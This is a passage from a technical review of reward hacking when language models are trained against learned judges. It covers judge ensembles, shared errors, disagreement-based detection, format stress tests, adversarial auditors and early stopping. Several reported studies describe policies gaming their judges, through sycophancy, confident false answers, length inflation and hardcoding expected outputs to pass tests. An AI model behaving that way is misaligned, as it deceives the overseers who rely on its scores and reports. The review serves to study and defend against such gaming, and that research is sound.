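No way of combining the five judges clearly beat the plain mean. On the 120 held-out problems, the mean picked a correct answer 12 times. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and a set of weights based on how the judges' errors correlate each did so 13 times. CARE, which is designed to model the judges' common biases, did so 11 times, and the single judge that had looked best on the earlier problems did so 9 times. A difference of one problem out of 120 is almost no evidence about which rule is better.

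At least one of the 32 candidates was correct for 44 of those problems, so every rule missed most of the available correct answers. The generator solved only about 3% of problems on a typical attempt. The audit also covered only one task and did not train a policy. It is therefore better evidence about how ensembles handle rare correct answers than about how much they would help a capable policy.

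Afrin and Shihab had earlier compared a few panels using two small generators. With 32 candidates, a panel of four judges from three model families reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the selected answer and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Based on how their errors correlated, the four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

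That figure may be too low. The researchers measured errors against another learned judge, so any random mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four panel members. They also tested only one panel, so the comparison partly reflects which four judges were in it.

### Training on several language-model judges

Choosing among 32 answers puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than training does. Recent training runs with several language-model judges have had mixed results.

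Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with rubrics. Training with each of five judges separately raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339. Training on the averaged ratings of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave a score of 0.307, well below the 0.338 from DeepSeek alone. Averaging a good judge's ratings with a worse judge's can weaken the better judge's signal.

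The result improved when the researchers ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt. If the judges' ratings for an answer differed by more than 30% of the rating scale, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the remaining answers to that prompt. An answer with an exactly average reward has no direct effect on the policy.

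Suppose two judges rate an answer 9 and 3 out of 10, and the other answers average 5. If the answer's score is the mean of its two ratings, it gets 6, so training makes it more probable even though one judge gave it a 3. Under the new rule it gets 5, and training makes it neither more nor less probable. The rule affected about 5% of answers and raised the HealthBench score to 0.347.

The full method also gives more weight to more confident ratings, and it reached 0.364. This requires access to the probabilities behind each judge's ratings, so the researchers paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, so the final score isn't fully independent of the training. The gain was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a more independent test made up of difficult science questions with definite answers. The best ensemble scored 0.412 on it, and the best single judge scored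 0.406.

Several of the judges also rewarded long answers. In a smaller HealthBench test, the model's answers averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after training on each of four judges separately. Combining judges that share this bias is unlikely to remove it. Adding a length penalty to one judge, GPT-4o-mini, reduced the average from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. When a developer knows about a shared error, correcting it directly may work better than adding judges.

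Judges can also share an error that makes them too strict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Lenient judges had taught the policies to guess, so they set thresholds so strict that the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

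The judges were particularly likely to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy answered only 12 such questions correctly among the 750 in the training data, and a majority vote of five judges from different developers rejected 10 or 11 of those 12 answers. On questions outside the training data, the two trained policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before training. Policies trained with an exact answer key as the judge refused to name at most 2%.

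The vote didn't help because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. In a comparison of four of them, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Requiring all five judges to accept an answer, with the same thresholds, could only have added rejections. Training hadn't erased the policies' knowledge of the capitals, since those trained on single judges still named most capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

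Rewarding a policy for agreeing with the most common answer among samples it produced before training caused much less damage. The policy lost 9% to 11% of the capitals and did about as well overall as when it was rewarded using the answer key. On this task, using five judges from different developers was worse for questions about capitals than using no outside judge.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* is the clearest test of whether judges from different families prevent accuracy from collapsing late in training. A model trained on its own judgments of whether its answers were correct improved from about 30% to over 90% accuracy on school mathematics. With much longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply. Its answers filled with phrases calling the result the only logical conclusion, and the judge tended to mark such answers correct.

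*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* then describes the same experiment with three frozen judges from other model families added to the original one. The combined reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The policy had found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

Showing the judge known answers worked better than adding more judges. The researchers returned to the single judge and showed it the correct answer for a random share of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable throughout the long training run when the judge saw answers to 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%. These problems had short numerical answers. A developer training on essays or medical advice would first need to find cases where someone can confidently say what the right verdict is.

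## What disagreement within an ensemble can and cannot detect

Reward models trained on the same comparisons usually agree about answers like those in the comparisons. As the policy trains, it begins to write other kinds of answers. If the members of an ensemble score these new answers very differently, they can't all be right. Training favors whatever scores highly, so the policy is probably exploiting at least one of them. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign of reward hacking that requires no held-out judge or new human labels.

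Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't show which member is wrong. One member may be scoring a bad answer too high, or another may be scoring a good answer too low. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because members agree both when they are all right and when they all make the same mistake.

### The part of the error that disagreement misses

Afrin and Shihab worked out how much of an ensemble's error shows up as disagreement. Suppose an ensemble has J members, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. In the simplest case, each member's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part, with variance rσ², and an independent part, with variance (1 − r)σ².

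Averaging reduces only the individual part, so

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/J)

Here disagreement means the variance of the members' scores for one answer. The shared part moves every score, and therefore the mean, by the same amount. It cancels when we subtract the mean from each score, which leaves

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − r) × (J − 1)/J

These two quantities add up to σ², so for members of a given accuracy, any error that doesn't appear as disagreement remains in the mean.

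The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

effective judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

The table applies the formulas to five members with an error variance of 1.

| Error correlation r | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
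| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

When members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the mean's error has 3.4 times the variance it would have if they were independent, but the members disagree 60% less. A developer choosing between two ensembles with equally accurate members who picked the one with less disagreement would therefore get the worse one.

The total error can also grow within a single training run. If disagreement rises, the members' individual errors have probably grown, and the rise is worth investigating. But suppose the policy finds answers that raise the variance of the shared error from 0.6 to 2.0, while the variance of the individual errors stays at 0.4. The variance of the mean's error then roughly triples, from 0.68 to 2.08, but disagreement stays at 0.32.

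Disagreement can also be high because members' scores have different zero points, which don't affect the ranking by the mean. A constant offset doesn't affect how disagreement changes on a fixed set of prompts, so tracking that change is more informative than comparing the level of disagreement between prompts.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

No cleverer statistic can get around this limit. Suppose an answer has quality q and member j makes an error of e_j, so its score is q + e_j. Now choose any amount h, which can differ from answer to answer, and imagine that the answer's quality is really q + h and that every member's error is e_j − h. Each member's score would then be

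(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

which is the same as before. Every statistic that a developer can calculate from the scores, including disagreement, is therefore the same in both cases, although the shared error differs by h. The scores can't show which case is real.

Suppose all five members of an ensemble give a 600-word answer about cooked rice a score of 10 and a 90-word answer a score of 7. The long answer may really be worth 10, or it may be worth 3, with every member overrating it by 7 points. Adding a sixth member that scores the answers the same way wouldn't help tell which is true.

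To tell these cases apart, a developer needs either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption that rules out one of the cases. CARE, one of the combining rules in Afrin and Shihab's audit of 31 judge combinations, assumes that quality and shared biases produce the scores in a particular way, so its corrections are only as reliable as that assumption.

### How much selection can exploit

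In best-of-n sampling, shared error matters because it is still in the mean when the ensemble picks a winner. Let v be the variance of the mean's error, and suppose that the error's tails are no fatter than those of a bell curve. Afrin and Shihab prove that when the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, then apart from any constant offset for the prompt,

average overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × log K)

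where overstatement is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its quality.

The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates, so it is enough to bound the average largest error. For any positive λ, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all the candidates, and the average of that sum is at most K × e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the average largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ to minimize this bound gives the formula.

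With 32 candidates, the bound is 1.18 for the five independent members in the table and 2.17 for those with a correlation of 0.6. With 1,024 candidates, the bounds are 1.67 and 3.07. Squaring the number of candidates raises the bound by 41%, while a correlation of 0.6 nearly doubles it at any number of candidates.

The formula gives only an upper bound on the overstatement. In simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the actual overstatement never exceeded 56% of that bound. A similar bound on the quality lost by not picking the best candidate is twice as large, and the actual loss never exceeded 12% of it.

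The bound is also much less useful for reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that depend on earlier scores, but only if the mean's error stays centered on zero, with equally thin tails, whatever the search has already found. Training can easily violate this condition by moving the policy toward answers that the whole ensemble overrates. Even for best-of-n, v has to be estimated from outside the ensemble, because it can't be determined from the ensemble's scores.

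### Measuring shared error with reference judges

Estimating v by subtracting a better judge's score from each member's score puts that judge's own error into every member's estimated error, where it can't be distinguished from error the members share.

Suppose five members have independent errors with variance 1, and the reference has independent errors with variance 0.5. Each member's estimated error then has variance 1.5, of which 0.5 is common to all five. The apparent correlation is 0.33, so the formula gives 2.1 effective judges instead of the true five. Disagreement remains 0.80 because the reference's error cancels out.

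A second reference can remove this distortion. For each answer, the method multiplies the mean's error relative to one reference by its error relative to the other, then averages these products over all answers. If the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's, the references' errors cancel on average, leaving only v. Afrin and Shihab tested this on 200,000 simulated errors with a true variance of 0.625.

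| Variance of each reference's error | Estimate with one reference | Estimate with two references |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The independence condition is hard to meet. In the ensemble with a correlation of 0.6, the mean's error has a variance of 0.68, of which 0.60 is shared. If both references also make the shared error, the method subtracts it and returns 0.08, so the ensemble appears safest when every available judge makes the same error. An exact check paired with a learned judge is more likely to meet the condition than two language models are, even if different companies built them.

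In practice, reference reward models can disagree badly. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models, one built on Llama 3 and one on Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The correlation shouldn't be negative if both models measured the same quality with independent noise. On the open-ended prompts, the estimated loss in quality from the ensemble's choices was 4.0 when measured by one model and 7.3 when measured by the other.

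They then tried to use the two-reference method to produce a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on overstatement, for a real task. The task was school mathematics, where an exact check of the final answer served as both the measure of true quality and an error-free first reference. The second reference was a Llama 3 reward model. They compared two answers to each of 80 problems, so any offset shared by both answers to a problem canceled.

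The estimates of v were small, with a median of 0.017 for scores between 0 and 1. But a guarantee must allow for an unlucky sample. With a 2.5% risk of being wrong, the allowance was

4 × √(log 40 / (2 × 80)) ≈ 0.61

or about 36 times the median estimate. The 4 comes from the largest differences that the scoring scale allows. Afrin and Shihab calculated certificates for 855 combinations of judges, combining rules and numbers of candidates, and every limit came out at the maximum the scale permits. The certificates were valid but uninformative. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

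### How well disagreement tracks errors in practice

Kohli's nine judges had correlated errors that made them worth only about 2.2 independent votes, but their majority verdict was still more reliable when they all agreed. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. These figures imply that flagging every item with any disagreement would have caught 251 of the majority's 280 errors, or 90%. But it would have flagged two thirds of all items, usually when the majority was right, and missed 29 unanimous mistakes. With independent judges, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong.

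Adding judges would have helped very little. As the number of judges J grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the average error correlation. That limit is about 2.6 for this panel, and five of the nine judges already provided 1.96 on average. Choosing judges from different companies also helped little, since the average error correlation was 0.389 between model families and 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

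Some of this correlation could come from the reference labels. Kohli used the majority of 100 human labels as the truth, and on ambiguous items the majority can be partly arbitrary, which would look like an error shared by all nine judges. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. It was worth 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, a task closer to reward modeling.

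Unanimous verdicts can be reliable even when the effective number of judges is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models with three prompts each to check labels on product descriptions, such as whether the text supports a given color. The 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. An expert review found no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts, compared with 12 in 300 split verdicts. Zero out of 100 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. The unanimous verdicts had also already matched the label from the program that generated the data, so agreement among the judges wasn't the only evidence for them. Nobody had optimized the descriptions to fool the judges, whereas reinforcement learning would.

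Both panels consisted of prompted language models that chose labels. Gleave and Irving tested reward models more directly. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they compared how much the members disagreed about which was better with how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's.

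The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so even the larger ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Disagreement was a weak sign of error, and many of the ensemble's largest errors occurred where its members agreed.

The members all came from one pretrained model, which limits their diversity, as Eisenstein and colleagues found. Gleave and Irving extrapolated from their own results to suggest that thousands of members might be enough. The formulas above give reason to doubt this, because adding members makes disagreement a less noisy measure of individual error but doesn't make it measure shared error.

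Using disagreement to decide what people should label hasn't worked well either. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on 4,096 comparisons, and choosing those on which an ensemble disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. In a small test, Afrin and Shihab trained policies on prompts selected either by disagreement or at random. Selecting by disagreement improved the held-out score by an average of 0.023 over three training runs, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. Neither experiment rules out a benefit, because the first covered only summaries, where random choice may be hard to beat, and the second was too small.

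Disagreement helps find ambiguous prompts and errors that only one member makes. It is a poor way to decide which answers to trust, because filtering by it can discard difficult but good answers and keep bad ones that every member scores highly. A developer with time to read 50 answers should include some with high scores and low disagreement, where shared errors are most likely.

### Stress tests that change the style and keep the content

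One way to add outside information is to rewrite an answer without changing its quality and see whether its score changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses this idea. The proof above works because an answer's quality could be anything, but if turning bullet points into a paragraph leaves quality unchanged, any change in score must be a change in the judge's error. This holds even if every judge shares a preference for bullet points, and the test needs only one judge.

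For each answer, the test makes five rewrites that change the format but keep the content and roughly the same length. Another five paraphrase the content or extract its main points while keeping the format. It then calculates

G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

where each drop is the original score minus the average score of the rewrites. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) A G above 0.6 counts as a sign that the answer owes its score mainly to its format.

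In one of their examples, a judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10, and people gave it 7.9. Its format drop was 0.08 and its content drop 0.15, so G is 0.35. Another summary had many headings and bullet points but repetitive content. The judge gave it 8.2 and people gave it 5.1. Changing its format lowered the judge's score by 0.31, but changing its content raised the score by 0.12, so the content drop is −0.12 and G is 1.63. G can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues give for it when a drop is negative, so it seems wise to look at the two drops separately as well.

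The full system combines the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings and one that flags correct answers with invalid reasoning. People had labeled 1,200 answers from four kinds of task as exploiting the judge or not. For summaries graded by GPT-4, 74.2% of the combined system's alarms were correct, and it caught 78.6% of the exploits.

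Across all tasks, the combined system had an F1 score of 0.734, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of exploits caught. Without the stress test, the system's score fell to 0.694. Alarms based on disagreement among judges scored between 0.66 and 0.69. The combined system's improvement over these alarms is modest, and only part of it comes from the stress test.

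The alarms are also less reliable when exploits are rare. In this test, exploits made up about 17% of the answers, and the system caught about 75% of them while wrongly flagging about 6% of the other answers. If only 2% of a policy's answers were exploits, as might happen early in training, about four out of five alarms would be false at the same rates.

The most serious limitation is that a rewrite can reveal only errors that depend on what it changes. Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples each of three exploits that don't depend on format. The stress test caught 14.2% of confident false statements, 11.7% of answers that merely agreed with the user and 18.3% of invented citations. The detector that compares the judge with human ratings caught 67% to 71% of them, but only because it has those ratings.

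The test also assumes that the rewrites preserve quality. Automatic checks compare the meaning of the two versions, and people judged about 87% of a sample of rewrites equivalent. When a format rewrite failed the checks, the false alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. Format is sometimes part of the quality, since numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow. A policy can also learn to avoid the test. When Akter and colleagues trained models to keep exploiting the judge without being sensitive to the rewrites, the share of correct alarms fell from 74.2% to 65.9%.

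### An auditor trained to recognize exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector on examples of exploitation. This auditor is a small network that takes in a reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before its final score, and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The idea is that the activations may distinguish answers that the final layer scores the same.

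The examples of exploits come from a second policy, called the hacker, which is trained against the frozen reward model. The hacker's reward rises with the reward model's score and falls when the auditor identifies its answer as an exploit. The auditor trains on the hacker's answers at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other. The auditor's examples of good answers are the ones people preferred in the original comparisons, after a check against a separate measure for the task.

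Not every high-scoring answer from the hacker is an exploit, so the researchers select the suspicious ones. An answer is suspicious if it scores well above the answer people preferred and also differs from the rejected answer in an unusual way. To check the second condition, they compare how the activations change from the rejected answer to the hacker's answer with how they change from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The difference is unusual if the two changes don't point in roughly the same direction.

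The trained auditor then adjusts the reward for a new policy:

reward = proxy score × (auditor's confidence)^γ

where γ sets how strict the adjustment is. With γ = 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with a confidence of 0.21 keeps 4%.

The main detection test used 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high proxy scores. The reward model gave the two groups almost identical average scores, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 for the good answers and 0.34 for the exploits. The auditor's average confidences were further apart, at 0.89 and 0.21, so the activations do seem to contain information that the score discards.

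In another test, the auditor ranked a good answer above an exploit 82% of the time on average. Beigi and colleagues report better results for answers with high proxy scores, where the auditor flagged 4% to 7% of good answers and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. Those error rates would imply a ranking accuracy of at least 85%, so the two results probably come from different sets of answers, and 82% is the safer figure to plan with.

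Beigi and colleagues also compared policies trained with different defenses. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests with tricks such as hardcoding the expected outputs.

| Training judge | Sycophancy | Average summary length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
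| One reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on examples found through ensemble disagreement | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor reduced all three problems the most, and its policy solved 38.4% of coding tasks on held-out tests, compared with 36.5% for the ensemble's. Beigi and colleagues think that searching for disagreement missed many exploits because the reward models shared biases from their training data. They didn't measure the correlation between the models' errors, but the explanation fits the formulas at the start of this section.

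An auditor works best on the kind of exploit it was trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, ranked answers correctly 75% to 77% of the time. When they were trained on either of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse, accuracy was only 55% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, so it can't audit a commercial language model that returns only text.

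The auditor's outside information comes mainly from the original preference data and the task-specific checks. If labelers consistently preferred confident mistakes and the checks didn't catch them, the auditor would learn to treat such mistakes as good answers. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy.

The auditor also stays frozen while the new policy trains. It is expected to hold up because it has already faced a hacker trying to evade it, but a long run could still find answers that the reward model overrates and the auditor fails to flag. The auditor can no longer serve as an independent check on that policy once its confidence is part of the reward.

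## When stopping early on a true metric works and when it fails

Early stopping is simpler than the other checks. The developer saves checkpoints during training, measures each one with a true metric and keeps the one that scores highest. In the cooked-rice example, the developer keeps step 100, although the training judge scores step 300 highest. The untrained policy should be among the candidates, because some runs make answers worse from the start.

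A developer can apply early stopping after the run, by choosing among the saved checkpoints, or during it, by halting once the metric has failed to improve for several evaluations in a row. Halting saves computation, but a noisy dip in the metric can end the run while the model is still improving.

### Why a path toward the proxy can turn away from the truth

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that needs a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, but no true metric during training. They studied agents in small artificial worlds with a finite number of states (situations) and actions. They described each policy with a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape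 such as a polygon or a cube.

A reward function assigns a value to each action in each state. A policy's total reward is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Every reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies. If the reward vector has length 1, moving one unit at an angle φ to it raises the reward by cos φ. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how far they differ.

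Training starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it bends to follow that side because no policy exists beyond it. The path bends further at each new side, and once it points more than 90° away from the true reward's direction, the true reward falls.

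The table shows this in a plane where the true reward is 40° from the proxy. The path can bend away from the true reward or toward it.

| Path's angle to the proxy | Proxy gain per unit moved | True gain if the path bends away | True gain if the path bends toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.94 |

The proxy gains are the same in both cases, so they can't show which way the path has bent. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop as soon as the true reward could fall for any true reward within an angle θ of the proxy. That happens when the path has turned more than 90° − θ, which is the same as

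gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

With θ = 40° and a proxy vector of length 1, the threshold is 0.64, so the rule continues through the second row and stops before the third. Stopping there avoids a loss if the path bends away from the true reward, but gives up a fast gain if the path bends toward it.

Tests of the rule covered grid worlds, random worlds and branching trees, with 30,400 data points in all. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every one of these declines, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops when the worst true reward that θ allows would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

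The guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the real angle. Otherwise, the policy can decline as much as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert evaluations, so the rule needs outside information after all. It also requires the frequency of every action in every state. For a language model, each possible stretch of text is a separate state, so exact calculation is infeasible.

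A cruder version would stop training when the proxy score rises more slowly as the policy moves. That probably wouldn't work for language models, since the proxy scores in the 2022 gold-judge experiment kept climbing, with no bend in the curve where quality began to fall. The geometry is more useful for explaining why quality can fall after a long period of real improvement, and why it often doesn't fall at all.

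### A KL penalty as a form of early stopping

A penalty on KL divergence also limits how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same for every strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, so it had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalized run at that point.

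The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so the penalized runs had a larger gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend heavily on their training settings.

If early stopping and a KL penalty are equivalent, stopping is more convenient, because the developer has to choose the penalty's strength before training but can choose a checkpoint after seeing the scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B against a standard reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy gave better answers than one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty leaves the policy too little room to improve.

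### Runs with a peak, and a way to slow the decline

The ordinary runs by Yang and colleagues show how much stopping early can help. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics, the held-out judge's score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical prompts, peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The held-out score fell much further in the science run. On ResearchQA, the set of research questions, it peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and was about 46% at step 600, so a developer who kept the last checkpoint would have lost 21.5 points.

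Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random share of the criteria in each rubric at each training step, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so the scores stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Yang and colleagues explain the idea with a short calculation. Suppose an answer leads its group's average by an amount a_k on criterion k, after weighting. If each criterion is left out with probability f, the answer's total lead has

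average = (1 − f) × (sum of a_k)

variance = f × (1 − f) × (sum of a_k²)

Two answers can each lead by 4 points under the full rubric, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a less reliable signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition, not a proven mechanism.

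The table gives the held-out judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, average of steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout changed the medical peak by at most 0.3 points and raised the science peak by about 2. It helped more late in training, by up to 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, so most of its benefit came after a developer could have stopped. Stopping early also helped more than dropout. The best science checkpoint from the ordinary run scored 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average with dropout, and both dropout runs still fell by more than 16 points from their peaks.

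Dropout is more valuable to a developer who can't grade many checkpoints, because it reduces the harm from stopping late. It adds no calls to the judge. When the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data, the policy trained with half the criteria left out stayed ahead.

On the medical task, leaving out 20% to 50% of the criteria gave late averages at or above the ordinary run's. Leaving out 60% lowered the average by half a point, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to describe a good answer. Another method gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most. Its peak of 31.0% was almost the same as the other runs' peaks, but its late average of 27.0% was lower than the ordinary run's.

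Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out similar criteria together, a method called Block Dropout. If three criteria restate one requirement and each is independently left out half the time, all three are missing in only one step out of eight, so meeting the requirement is still rewarded in the other seven. Leaving the three out as a block removes that reward in half of the steps. Block Dropout improved the late held-out score in all six combinations of task and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

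Some of these gains are within the variation between runs. The largest medical improvement from ordinary dropout, 3.0 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter configuration that the researchers ran twice, and it disappeared in the second run. Block Dropout's 2.8-point advantage comes from comparing it with that weaker second run, whereas in the earlier pair of runs it was 1.1 points behind. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes, usually by more.

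### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated their medical runs on HealthBench every 50 steps, using GPT-4.1 to grade answers to the same 1,000 prompts. With the weak training judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The training judge's own score was highest at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop early.

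They also propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. It compares what the policy writes when it can read the rubric with what it would write without it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
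3. Calculate the same average for the same answer with only the prompt in view.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the answers.

The expected gap is zero or negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. Suppose the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is then −0.4, so hiding the rubric makes a typical token about 0.67 times as probable (e^−0.4). If training narrows the gap to −0.2, the factor rises to 0.82, and what the policy writes without the rubric has moved closer to what it would write with it. If the policy then learns to raise the judge's score with answers that don't resemble those, the gap widens again.

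In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked, meaning it was nearest zero, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In medicine with the weak judge, the two peaks fell on the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies and 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Following the training judge to the end gave a score between 0.45% and 1.81% below it.

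Those last figures also show that even the wrong choice lowered the panel's score only slightly in these runs. Matching the peak to within 100 steps isn't a very demanding test either when the panel's scores stay nearly flat for that long.

The gap could also have narrowed because the answers written with the rubric in view got worse, closer in quality to the ordinary ones. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade such answers throughout the two weak-judge runs and found their quality stable, at 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped narrowing.

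The measure takes few resources and appears to work when the judge misapplies the rubric. It can't detect a fault in the rubric itself, because it uses answers written to satisfy the rubric as the target.

### Metrics that never turn down

Early stopping depends on the metric falling, but a policy that has learned to exploit the metric may never make it fall. In the runs with the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained, early stopping would have kept one of the most deceptive checkpoints. The gold score rose faster late in those runs, and a jump like that is a good reason to read some answers before accepting the score.

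Early stopping can also fail when the metric is accurate but doesn't measure what gets worse. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's score and the self-internalization gap both improved until the last checkpoint or close to it, and HealthBench leveled off near its highest value. A developer relying on any of the three would have trained almost to the end. Yet when the panel judged without a rubric, it rated the final answers as more complete but worse overall than the untrained policy's.

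Where a run peaks therefore depends on how the metric weights different qualities. Suppose completeness scores 4, 5, 6 and 7 at four successive checkpoints, while accuracy scores 6, 6, 5 and 3. The fourth checkpoint is best if the metric counts only completeness, and the second is best if accuracy has twice the weight of completeness. With equal weights, the second and third tie. Tracking the qualities separately would reveal the conflict, but the developer would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for completeness.

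### What stopping leaves in place

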